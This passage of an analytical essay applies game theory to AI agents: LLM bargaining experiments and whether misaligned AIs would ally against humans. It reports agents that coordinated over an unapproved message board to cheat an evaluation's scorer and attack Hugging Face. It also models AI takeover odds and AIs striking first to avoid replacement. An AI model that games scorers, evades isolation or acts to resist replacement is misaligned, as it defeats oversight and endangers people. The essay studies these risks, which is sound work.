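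The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned the same 28.5 as the larger version, but the students paired with it averaged only 18.8, compared with 32.0 for those paired with the larger version. Higher reasoning settings again made little difference. Without special instructions, Llama and Qwen models were somewhat less cooperative than GPT-oss and earned slightly more.

All of these games paired a model with past human choices, so they don't show what two models would do if each had learned that the other tends to give way.

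### Taking turns

When a game is repeated, two players with opposed preferences can share the gains by taking turns. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether models find this solution. They had GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play 1,224 two-player games from several families, each lasting ten rounds.

The models did best where both players wanted the same outcome. GPT-4 scored 0.99 of the maximum in such games, 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma and 0.80 in "biased" games, a category that includes games where each player prefers a different equilibrium. The maximum is what a player would get if both players did whatever suited that player best. A player who shares the gains fairly therefore scores below it, so the raw scores exaggerate the models' difficulty with biased games.

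A closer test used Battle of the Sexes, a game much like the concert example. The players get 10 and 7 if both choose the first option, 7 and 10 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Perfect turn-taking gives each player an average of 8.5 per round, which is only 0.85 of the most one player can get in a round, although no arrangement yields a higher total.

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so the two matched half the time. That works out to an average score of 5 for GPT-4 and 3.5 for the program. Both would have scored higher if GPT-4 had alternated too.

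GPT-4 could identify the pattern in the program's moves. When the researchers asked it to predict the next move, it was correct from the fifth round on, and from the third when it was only observing the game. Relabelling the options or changing the cover story made no difference. When the researchers changed the payoffs, GPT-4 switched to whichever option now gave it the higher payoff and stayed there.

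GPT-4 coordinated more successfully, with both people and programs, when it had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Its earlier failures therefore came at least partly from not using predictions it could already make.

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. Defection is the equilibrium choice in a game with a known last round, so this is not a mistake by the standards of game theory. But GPT-4 resumed cooperating when told in the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes. In the sharing game, an agent without that information might turn one accidental seizure into permanent conflict.

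GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may take turns more readily. The result is still a useful warning that an agent can understand a fair arrangement and not follow it.

### Reaching an equilibrium that the prompt has named

Kang (2026) is more optimistic. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang proves that, under certain conditions, agents in an infinitely repeated game will come close to equilibrium play without special training for it.

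In the main version of the argument, each agent has a list of strategies the other might be following and a probability for each. After every round it updates the probabilities, draws one strategy at random according to them, and plays the best reply to it. As evidence accumulates, almost all the probability falls on strategies that are equivalent, for the agent's purposes, to the one the other is really following. The agent's reply is then close to the best reply to the other's actual play. When this is true of both agents, they are close to an equilibrium.

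The proof requires that an agent's initial list of strategies the other agent might be using include the real one. Suppose B will demand 7 until A gives in, but A's list contains only strategies in which B accepts 5 or less. A can keep updating forever without learning what B is doing. Kang also excludes a class of games in which learning is incompatible with playing best replies.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will approach. A and B could learn to expect 7–3, 3–7 or permanent seizing, and any of these would satisfy the theorem.

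Kang's experiments bring out the difference. Two copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played five games, with 20 runs per game. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200. The copies used one of three procedures:

- Choose an action directly, with the model's reasoning turned off.
- Predict the other's next action, then choose, as in the procedure that helped GPT-4.
- Infer the other's whole strategy, then choose the plan that does best against it.

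All three procedures reached some equilibrium in every scored round of Battle of the Sexes and of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection also counts. Kang then set a harder task, in which the prompt described a particular cooperative path and encouraged each copy to expect the other to follow it. The next table shows how often play matched that path, first when the copies knew the payoffs and then when they had to learn them from noisy results.

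| Game | Payoffs | Direct choice | Predict one move | Infer strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Known | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Learned | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Known | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Learned | 0% | 15% | 72.7% |

With learned payoffs, the copies in Battle of the Sexes also matched each other in every scored round under all three procedures. So when the simpler procedures scored 0 per cent on the named path, the copies had coordinated every time on the outcome that the prompt had not named. Copies of the same model can agree very reliably on who gets the larger payoff without following instructions about it.

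The planning procedure followed the named path, but the prompt had already selected the equilibrium. Kang acknowledges this and describes the experiment as a test of whether a model can carry out a cooperative strategy once it has favourable beliefs about its partner. Two developers with opposed interests might not write the same path into their prompts. If A's prompt named 7–3 and B's named 3–7, each agent would start with a confident but mistaken belief about the other.

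The model also did only part of the planning. It named the strategy it thought the other agent was following, and a program then simulated a set of possible replies and picked the best. The result shows what a model can do with this kind of support when it plays against a copy of itself.

### When models haggle with each other

Negotiation, in which agents exchange offers, may matter more than focal points once models do business for different owners. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite two experiments on how well models negotiate. Deng and others found in 2024 that models bargain with considerable skill, broadly in line with Rubinstein's theory of alternating offers. But Zhu and others found in 2025 that models differ greatly in how good a deal they can get.

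Rubinstein's theory predicts a single division, so the result from Deng and others concerns an easier problem than choosing among many equilibria. The gaps that Zhu and others found suggest that negotiating skill also affects the split. If A runs on a model that negotiates better than B's, A may get 7 of the 10 units even though their alternatives and patience are the same.

Neither result gives much reason to expect frequent deadlock. The study of 160 buying and selling tasks mentioned earlier also found that models agreed easily, though often on poor terms. But agreement between accommodating models is weak evidence about how models will behave when their owners want them to win. Hadfield and Koh noted in 2025 that researchers had few benchmarks for how agents perform in groups.

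Like the developers in the concert game, owners may also be tempted to make their agents stubborn. Hadfield and Koh point out that someone who bargains through a human representative can choose the representative's preferences only within practical limits, whereas the owner of an AI agent could, in principle, choose the agent's preferences quite freely. They warn that if owners compete through the preferences they choose, the result could be a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus.

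Pricing algorithms can also find joint gains without negotiating. Hadfield and Koh report that independent agents, including ones built on language models, have kept prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games. This is good evidence of tacit cooperation but weaker evidence of how agents divide gains, because each seller collects its profit from its own customers and the sellers don't have to split a shared total.

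### Goals from a prompt and habits from shared training

In nearly all of these experiments, the model's only incentive is the points promised in the prompt, and nothing happens to it if it gets 7 instead of 10. A model that gives up a disc in the Bargaining Table may be fair-minded, or may be writing what a reasonable player would write. An agent with a lasting goal of its own, which more resources would always help it achieve, could be much less accommodating.

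Whether current models have such goals is disputed. Hadfield and Koh cite several studies in which models chose consistently enough to look like agents maximising a utility function. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell question whether those preferences are stable. If a model's preferences shift with the wording of a question, the experiments show only how it plays a part that someone has described to it, and we can't infer from them how hard it would bargain for what it wanted.

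The results might be worse if the agents did not share training. Kang's players were copies of one model, and Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families did. Even rival developers train on much of the same public text, so their models partly agree on what stands out. In the cross-play experiments with reinforcement learning, separately trained agents clashed over fairness, which shows how easily agreement can break down when developers train agents towards different standards.

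Shared habits also help agents less in dividing gains than in coordinating. If A and B are copies that both tend to ask for 5, they will agree, but if both have learned to ask for 7, their demands will conflict unless something distinguishes them and indicates which should yield.

### The agents that shared a message board

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents acted together outside a laboratory game when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI before reporting on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

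About 1,200 agents took part in the wider collaboration between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They ran in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from one another, but communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

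The agents were supposed to have no contact, but the board let them build on each other's work. Within four hours they had a way of cheating that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days researching together how to get the automatic scorer to accept the results. This cooperation was far more elaborate than choosing the same city or year.

But it was probably not a bargaining problem. An agent could post a cheating method that worked for everyone and still benefit from it just as much, because using the method didn't use it up. The agents also had similar tasks and the same scorer to get past. They may have disagreed about who should do which part of the work, but they had no fixed prize to split.

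The case shows that a shared aim and a way to communicate can be enough for hundreds of agents to work together, at least for a few days. It provides little evidence about agents with rival aims. If the evaluation had rewarded only the ten highest-scoring agents, every useful message would have helped a competitor, and each agent would have had a reason to withhold its discoveries or ask for something in return.

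## Whether AI agents with different goals would act together against humans

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no fixed prize to split. Suppose instead that agents A and B have different goals and could together take control of resources that humans now hold. They would have to divide those resources. They might fail to agree on shares, or one might refuse to take part because it expected the other to take everything afterwards.

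Some people hope that such disputes would protect humans. Misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, would probably also be at odds with one another, so humans might play them off against each other. Thane Ruthenis (2023) rejects this hope in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*.

### Why rivals might still strike a deal

Ruthenis considers several AIs of roughly equal ability that are hostile to each other, and humans who are weaker but hold what the AIs want. Powerful rivals have often exploited a weaker party together. For example, oligarchs who hate and fear one another live off the same poor population, and colonisers from enemy nations have enslaved the same peoples. Ruthenis attributes this to communication rather than loyalty. The rivals can talk to each other faster and more often than they can to the weaker party,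 so they get more chances to shape the outcome.

In Ruthenis's main example, a tribe meets two industrial nations that are old enemies. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. That nation takes the offer seriously because the tribe asks for little. But before it next meets the tribe, it meets its enemy many times to discuss territory and perhaps a trade treaty. In one of these meetings, it tries to win a minor point by hinting that the tribe is hostile. The enemy becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work. Once the enemy knows what the tribe has proposed, it makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the territory between them.

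The story explains why the tribe loses, but it assumes the nations can agree on their own shares. Constant contact helps them agree, since they can propose any number of splits between 7–3 and 3–7, but it doesn't remove every cause of delay. In Fearon's war of attrition, the length of the standoff depends on what each side loses by waiting, so exchanging messages a thousand times faster would not end it sooner.

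In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if there were 20 superintelligences (AIs far more capable than people) with different goals, the natural equilibrium would be that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He thinks they could verify each other's commitments by reasoning about each other's code, which humans can't do reliably enough to join them. In his example, an AI that wants only staples commits to sharing half the universe with one that wants only paperclips, in return for its cooperation. Yudkowsky thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

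In *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), Peter McCluskey interprets Yudkowsky as expecting agreements that give each AGI at least as much as it could have got through conflict. That requirement sets a minimum for each agent but doesn't determine the division. In the earlier example of an even fight over 10 units, it allows every split from 3–7 to 7–3. An even split of the universe is an obvious choice for two equal agents, but no split is as obvious for 20 agents that differ in strength. Rasmusen would require an argument for one split over the others, but Yudkowsky doesn't give one, and his argument is mostly about why humans would be left out.

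He could reply that the agents don't need to agree exactly on what is fair, because his rule for responding to unfair offers keeps losses small when their views are close.

### Why they might fail to coordinate

Some warnings about AI takeover assume that AIs would coordinate, without arguing for it. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* assumes that humans have, "for some weird reason", built AIs that try to overthrow humanity together, and examines how they might succeed. That is a sensible way to study what AIs could do, but it gives no reason to think that A and B would cooperate. Copies of one system with the same goal would have an obvious reason to, but A and B have different goals. If both always want more resources, even a small difference in their goals makes them rivals for everything they could take.

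Yudkowsky's bargain also requires the AIs to verify each other, which is an unsolved problem (see the section on commitments). AIs from different companies have no obvious way to read each other's code, whereas each company can inspect its own AI. McCluskey adds that an AGI's values may not fit into an explicit formula that others could check.

McCluskey expects AIs of roughly human intelligence to be worse than people at this kind of cooperation. Evolution selected people heavily for the ability to understand each other, and he thinks developers will probably put less weight on such skills. GPT-4 failed to take turns even though it could predict its partner's moves, which partly supports his view. He thinks closer cooperation would come later, but he can't predict how long the delay would be and doesn't know how much humans would gain from it.

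McCluskey's post mainly responds to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that expects many different AIs to check one another as the branches of the American government do. He points out that those checks work because politicians can collude only to a limited extent, and that AIs will have better tools for cooperating, such as exchanging their internal representations of an idea directly instead of putting it into words. He thinks the outcome will probably fall somewhere between the book's optimism and Yudkowsky's pessimism, and finds it "fairly scary" that he can't say which is closer.

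Developers could make coordination harder. One proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler, which McCluskey reviews, is to use AI systems that keep no memory from one task to the next. This would remove the basis for cooperation in repeated games, because agents can't reward or punish behaviour they don't remember. McCluskey gives Drexler's ideas a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution, but doubts that typical developers would accept the drawbacks unless concern about collusion were widespread.

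AIs might also fight one another, since they would have different goals and owners. People already take sides against each other, so future conflicts could set one group of AIs and humans against another. In the first reply to Ruthenis's post, a commenter objects that colonisers also raced and fought each other for territory, and that tribes chose sides. The commenter adds that victorious allies tend to fall out, as the West and the Soviet Union did straight after the Second World War. Ruthenis asks how often the colonised ended up better off as a result. The commenter answers that results varied widely, with the Cherokee faring much better than the Pequot, and that the choice of ally probably mattered.

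The colonial cases suggest that rivals can fight each other and still dispossess a third party. So humans would not necessarily be safe even if A and B could never form an alliance. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) notes that one of two misaligned AGIs might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think humans would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If one new AGI in ten shares human values, a single AGI in control has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly. If a large number survive instead, about a tenth of them will side with humans, who may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. (*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes another benefit of rivalry, since an AI that steals too much drives humans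 to its competitors.) But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument is much weaker if the other nine tenths combine against humans. The two philosophers also warn that humans could become "civilian casualties" of a long war among AIs.

### What a joint attempt is worth

A simple model shows when A and B could both expect to gain from acting together against the humans. Each gets 2 if it does nothing. A joint attempt to take the humans' resources succeeds with probability q. If it succeeds, A and B have 10 to divide. If it fails, both get 0.

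An agent that would receive a share x after a success expects qx from trying, so it prefers trying to staying put if x is more than 2/q. The other agent prefers trying if its share, 10 − x, is also more than 2/q.

| Chance of success, q | Smallest acceptable share | Largest share the other will allow | Joint expected gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2 |
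| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| below 0.4 | none | none | negative |

Better odds, like more patience in the repeated game, widen the range of splits both agents would accept and increase what they lose by not agreeing. At q = 0.4, only the equal split is acceptable, and it leaves them no better off than staying put. At q = 0.8, the agents could argue over 5 of the 10 units, but failing to agree would lose them an average of 4 units between them.

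Better odds can therefore produce either a quick deal or a long dispute. Suppose the only possible deals are 7–3 and 3–7. At q = 0.8 the attempt is worth 5.6 to the agent with the larger share and 2.4 to the other. An agent that holds out instead of accepting the smaller share gives up only 0.4 per period while it waits, and gains 3.2 per period if the other concedes. The same balancing as in Fearon's standoff gives each agent a concession rate of r/8 and an average delay of 4/r, or about 38 periods at δ = 0.9. That is twice as long as in the original standoff, because an 80 per cent chance of 3 units is worth less than 3 units for certain. Humans would keep their resources during the standoff, but it would eventually end in an attempt.

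The size of the prize matters as much as the odds. With 1,000 units to win instead of 10, an equal split would be worth trying for at any q above 0.004. Yudkowsky and Ruthenis consider prizes as large as the universe, so nearly any share would be better than not acting. The agents could then dispute nearly the whole prize, though they would also lose an enormous amount if they failed to agree.

A and B may also consider acting alone. If A had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by itself and keeping all 10 units, it would expect 3. At q = 0.8, it would want at least 3.75 from an alliance. If each had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding alone, provided it moved first, each would want at least 6.25, and no split could satisfy both. An alliance can work only if the joint chance of success is at least the sum of the two separate chances. Otherwise, each agent has a reason to confront humans before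 the other does, as *Formal Analysis* describes.

Larger groups need better odds or a larger prize. If three agents each had 2 and the attempt needed all three, it would be worth making only if q were above 0.6. With five agents, the attempt would only break even if success were certain. For Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences, the prize would have to be worth more than 40, and the universe presumably is. But a larger group also has more ways to disagree, as in Ray's bargaining model.

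### Agreeing on shares before or after

A and B could agree on their shares before the attempt or divide the gains afterward. If they agree beforehand, each has to believe that the other will keep the agreement once humans are no longer an obstacle.

Repetition can provide that assurance if neither agent can overpower the other. After a success, A and B would play the sharing game from the first section. At δ = 0.9, the threat of permanent seizing can enforce any fixed share from 2.8 to 7.2. At q = 0.8, even an agent that expected the smallest of these shares would join, because its expected payoff would be 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24. A and B therefore don't have to settle the division in advance, as long as both are confident of reaching an enforceable split fairly quickly. If they expected to seize from each other forever after winning, each would expect only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and would not join.

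At q = 0.6, an agent needs a share of at least 3.3 for the attempt to be worthwhile. Repetition could enforce a share of 3, but an agent that received it would have done better not to take part. An agent would therefore want to agree on shares first, and a dispute over them could stop the attempt.

### When one ally ends up dominant

In the folk theorem, the threat of punishment keeps A and B from exploiting each other, so each must be able to punish the other. If a successful attempt against humans leaves one of them dominant, that agent can take all 10 units without being punished. Any promise it made beforehand to share them is therefore not credible, for the same reason that a growing power could not credibly promise B a permanent share.

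Suppose one of the two agents is sure to end up dominant. The weaker agent has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, and the stronger 70 per cent. The weaker agent then expects 0.3 × 10 × q, or 3q. The table compares this with an equal split enforced by a reliable device, such as a merged successor.

| Chance of success | Weaker agent, dividing later | Stronger agent, dividing later | Each agent, with an enforced equal split |
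|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3 |

A weaker agent that cares only about its average payoff joins at q = 0.8, since 2.4 is more than the 2 it has, but refuses at q = 0.6. The stronger agent would like to go ahead at 0.6, and both would gain from an enforced equal split. But if the stronger agent can't bind itself, the weaker agent won't believe its offer to split equally, so its strength prevents a deal it wants.

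At q = 0.8 the stronger agent has no such problem, and it does better by leaving the division until later. The weaker agent would accept anything above 3 in advance, because a certain 3 after a success is worth the same to it as a 30 per cent chance of 10. But it cannot get more than about 3 unless it can credibly threaten to stay out. An agent can therefore join an alliance knowing that its partner will probably take everything.

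A fight for dominance would make such alliances much rarer. If the fight reduced each agent's payoff by 2 units, the weaker agent would expect only 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 0.8 units from joining at q = 0.8, so it would refuse. Both would join only if each had at least a 45 per cent chance of winning the fight. They might avoid fighting by settling after the victory, but a settlement could give the weaker agent as little as the 1 unit it would expect from fighting.

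Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a way to think about how likely dominance is. In their simplest model, one AGI starts ahead of another, and each takes the same time to get ready to act. The leader needs a certain amount of time to prepare an attack, and the follower needs time to prepare a defence. The leader ends up in sole control if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the follower is behind. In one of their examples the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, so the leader is almost certain to win. In another, the lag averages 15, an attack takes about 30 and a defence about 3. The follower is then usually ready by time 18, and the leader has only a 0.3 per cent chance of ending up alone.

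They make a provisional case that attacks will take less time than defences and less time than the lag. Either condition is enough for the leader to win. Their evidence for the first claim comes from cybersecurity. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. The defender gains the advantage only with enough resources to find and fix most of the flaws.

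The model is about a leader and a follower that start as enemies, so it may overstate the danger between allies. A and B could build their defences against each other before the attempt, and the weaker agent could make this a condition of joining. They could also take over hardware in small steps and divide each part before taking the next. But such precautions take time, and either agent might use that time to prepare its own attack.

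### When the opportunity may not last

The agents might lose their opportunity during a standoff because humans improve their safeguards or a company releases a more capable AI that changes the balance. Suppose that in the standoff over 7–3 and 3–7, at q = 0.8, the opportunity disappears at a rate of 5 per cent per period and leaves both agents with 2. Each then concedes faster, at a rate of (r + 0.05)/8 instead of r/8. But in the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, there is still a 56 per cent chance that the opportunity disappears before either concedes at δ = 0.9, and a 77 per cent chance at δ = 0.99.

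The outlook for humans is worse if A and B can propose splits in between and know each other's preferences. The risk of losing the opportunity then works like impatience during the talks, giving each agent another reason to accept a reasonable offer immediately. This can reduce the holding out that Fearon traced to patience. It need not make the agreement harder to enforce, because the agents can be just as patient once the deal is made.

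Time pressure also favours acting first and dividing the gains later. If working out a binding agreement would take longer than the opportunity lasts, the weaker agent has to choose between joining without one and staying out. At q = 0.8 it joins, because it expects 2.4 from joining and 2 from staying out. At q = 0.6 it stays out.

Sometimes only one agent is running out of time to act, and it is easy to recruit because it has little to lose. If B's developers are about to replace it, staying put may be worth only 0.5 to B instead of 2. At q = 0.8, B would then accept a share as small as 0.63, or join for as little as a 6.25 per cent chance of ending up dominant. A could keep nearly everything, and little would stop the attempt.

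### Attitudes to risk and goals that fit together

The calculations so far assume that an agent values a 50 per cent chance of 10 units as much as 5 units for certain, but an agent with diminishing returns values the chance less. Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of what it gets. Staying put is then worth √2, or about 1.41. At q = 0.8 an enforced equal split is worth 0.8 × √5, or about 1.79, so both agents join. If one agent will take everything, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of being that agent expects only 0.4 × √10, or about 1.26, and stays out. The weaker agent, with its 30 per cent chance, expects about 0.76 and also stays out.

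Cautious agents of this kind need to agree on a split before they act, and fewer splits are acceptable to them. At q = 0.8 each needs a share of at least 3.1 instead of 2.5, and below q = 0.63 no split makes the attempt worthwhile. If they can't make binding agreements, the danger of losing everything afterwards may keep them from acting together.

Other agents might welcome the gamble. Suppose that A and B each have a project that needs 6 units, and that fewer are worth nothing to them. Each has only 2 now, so it would join the attempt at any odds that gave it some chance of 6. No split of 10 units would give both enough, but they could agree to toss a coin for all 10. Dividing the prize would then not prevent the attempt, although the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement afterwards if it could.

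A and B would have less to argue over if their goals required mostly different resources. If A mainly wanted computing hardware and B mainly wanted land, each might get nine tenths of the value it would get from having everything. That is worth 9 to each on the scale used here, so both would join at any q above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. They might still argue over the last tenth, but neither would have a good reason to give up the rest over it.

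Limited wants also make the division easy, but they make the attempt less attractive. Suppose that A can't use more than 3 units. B can give it 3 and keep 7, and A has no reason to ask for more. But A already has 2 units, and would risk them only if q were above two thirds. Agents that split 10 units equally and value every unit would take the risk if q were above 0.4. The paperclip and staple maximisers in Yudkowsky's example always want more, so they compete for every unit, but they also have the most to gain from an alliance. Humans could offer A the one unit it lacks, but they have little hope of satisfying the maximisers.

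## Humans as a possible partner in the bargain

While A and B argue over a 7–3 or 3–7 split, humans can make their own offers. They could, for example, promise A 6 units for its help against B. Whether this protects humans depends on what B can offer in reply.

### Deals that no group would leave

A coalition is any group of parties that act together, and its value is what the group can secure for itself no matter what everyone else does. A division of the gains is stable if no group could get more by leaving and acting on its own. Game theorists call the set of all stable divisions the core.

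Suppose A, B and the humans have 10 units to divide, and any two of them can secure all 10 and leave the third with nothing. A and B agree on 5–5. The humans then offer B 6 and keep 4, so B switches sides. A offers the humans 5, so they drop B. B then offers A 6, and the bidding continues. A stable division would have to give every pair at least 10. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 30, and since that sum counts each share twice, the shares would have to add up to at least 15. Only 10 units are available, so the core, the set of stable divisions, is empty.

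An empty core doesn't favour humans in particular, because any two parties that could make a binding agreement would shut out the third. A and B may be able to make one with each other sooner than either could with humans.

Humans can switch off both A and B, which gives the two AIs a shared reason to act against them. Without that shared reason, an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare would arguably have no more in common with another such AI than with humans, so it should treat humans as one more possible partner and join whoever offers the most. That argument also assumes that a pair with a human member is as strong as a pair of AIs.

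### A small human offer helps the AIs agree

Now suppose A and B can still secure 10 together, but either AI can secure only h with humans. All three can also secure 10. Since A and B could secure the full 10 without humans, a stable division gives humans nothing. It must also give each AI at least h, because humans could otherwise offer that AI a better deal. The AIs have only 10 to divide, so both can get at least h only if h is at most 5.

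| What an AI and humans can secure, h | A's share in a stable division |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| above 5 | no stable division |

At h = 4, a 7–3 split in A's favour is unstable because humans could offer B 3.5 and keep 0.5. But A can keep B by giving it one more unit, in which case the human offer narrows the AIs' dispute but brings humans nothing. Similarly, in Ruthenis's story of the tribe and the two industrial nations, the tribe's offer to one nation prompts a better offer from the other.

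Humans could also concentrate on one AI. If they can secure 7 with A and nothing with B, A's stable share is anything from 7 to 10, so A can use the human offer to get more out of B. If the amounts humans can secure with each AI add up to more than 10, for example 7 with A and 4 with B, no division is stable.

### When all three gain from avoiding a conflict

Humans can get a share in a stable division only if a deal that includes them is worth more than the AIs' alliance. Suppose a conflict would be destructive, so all three together can secure 12 while A and B alone can still secure 10. Humans can then get at most 2, because A and B would do better on their own if humans took more. Adding up the pairs as before gives 10 + 2h ≤ 24, so a stable division exists if h is at most 7.

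| h | A's stable share | Humans' stable share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 2 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| 6.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 1 to 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |

Stability guarantees humans something only when h is above 6. Below that, A and B may keep everything that peace saves.

Humans could increase the most they could get by reducing what A and B can secure without them. If the AIs' alliance were worth 8 instead of 10, humans could get up to 4 of the 12. One way to reduce its value is to make it harder for AIs to act together. The memoryless systems that Drexler proposed would do this, and a commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* expects AI services to be memoryless anyway. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests building AIs with very different designs. The reasoning comes from Schelling, who pointed out that a man with six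 bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate.

Another way is to make victory less valuable. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Humans do most of their computing on ordinary hardware, so AIs would lose much more than humans. The threat works only if A and B believe they can't disable the system first.

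### What humans could offer an AI

Ruthenis thinks humans have very little to offer. In one comparison, humans promise an AI two more paperclips for good work while the AI is discussing with other AIs how to divide the galaxy. If the AI could get an extra star system by covering for another AI, the human offer would hardly matter. In the coalition model, this view means h is close to 0.

Salib and Goldstein disagree, at least about AIs of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but might lose a war. Humans currently own all the computers. An AI that needed computing power for its own goals could earn some by, for instance, inventing a vaccine. But once the two sides had traded the resources each wanted, humans would need useful labour to sell.

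Salib and Goldstein think humans might still have something to offer AIs even if AIs became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in legal fees. Similarly, an AI with the goal of discovering as many prime numbers as possible might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could spend more of its computing power on primes.

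Whether an AI would hire people depends on which resource it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips can gain by hiring them. But people need energy, so an AI that is short of energy and does every job more efficiently than they do would do better to seize the power supply. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails in that case.

Trade can make peace worth much more than 12. If all three could secure 20 together and the AIs' alliance could still secure 10, humans could get up to 10. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy this way. Their argument shows that both sides can gain from trade but doesn't determine how they divide the gain. In the coalition model, humans could still get only their fallback unless h were above 10. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, so their model leaves out the danger that AIs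 will unite and the chance that they will bid against each other for human help.

In another reply to Ruthenis, the commenter who disputed the colonial analogy questions the assumption that none of the AIs care about humans. The commenter expects some AIs to be partly aligned with human values. These would tend to form a coalition because they share a concern for humans, and the misaligned AIs might then form a coalition against them. The commenter compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Ruthenis replies that many people do hold the view criticised in the post, but concedes that it is not the strongest argument of its kind.

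Humans could win over a partially aligned AI with a smaller share. Suppose h is 7 and A has an offer of 5 from B. An AI that doesn't care about humans would want more than 5 to switch, which leaves humans less than 2. If A valued each unit that humans keep at half a unit of its own, it would switch for anything above 3, and humans could keep almost 4. If h were 4, partial alignment would not be enough, because A would value even all 4 units less than B's offer.

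### Whether an AI would believe humans

A promise is worth less to an AI that doubts it. If A thinks humans have a 60 per cent chance of keeping their word, an offer of 6 is worth 3.6 to it, so an even split with B is better.

A has good reason for doubt under current law. AI companies own their systems and may delete them, retrain them or confiscate anything they earn. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to use this power, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and so do humans who foresee the strike. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

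| Humans' payoff, then AIs' | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A treaty would not solve the problem, because after a serious breach there might be no courts left, or nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt promises not to switch AIs off, because humans lose whatever such a right gives the AIs and so would be tempted to withdraw it later.

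They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking a peaceful opponent. Peaceful trade then becomes an equilibrium, although mutual attack remains one.

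Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But adding trades may not be enough, because even an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor δ from one trade to the next is above 0.9994. Frequent trading could meet this condition. If both sides discount the future by 10 per cent a year, about 170 trades a year are enough. But an AI that expects its owner to replace it within months would discount much more heavily, and might prefer to attack.

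Even without discounting, each side needs some confidence in the other. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 in total, a side should attack unless it thinks the other has at least a 91 per cent chance of staying peaceful. The threshold falls to 50 per cent if trade is worth 6,000, and to 17 per cent if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help create this confidence by showing that humans intend to trade.

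They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies that linked trade to peace as studies that found the opposite. This supports the general idea, but none of those people faced a trading partner that might soon do every job better than they could.

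### Bargaining with a party that keeps growing

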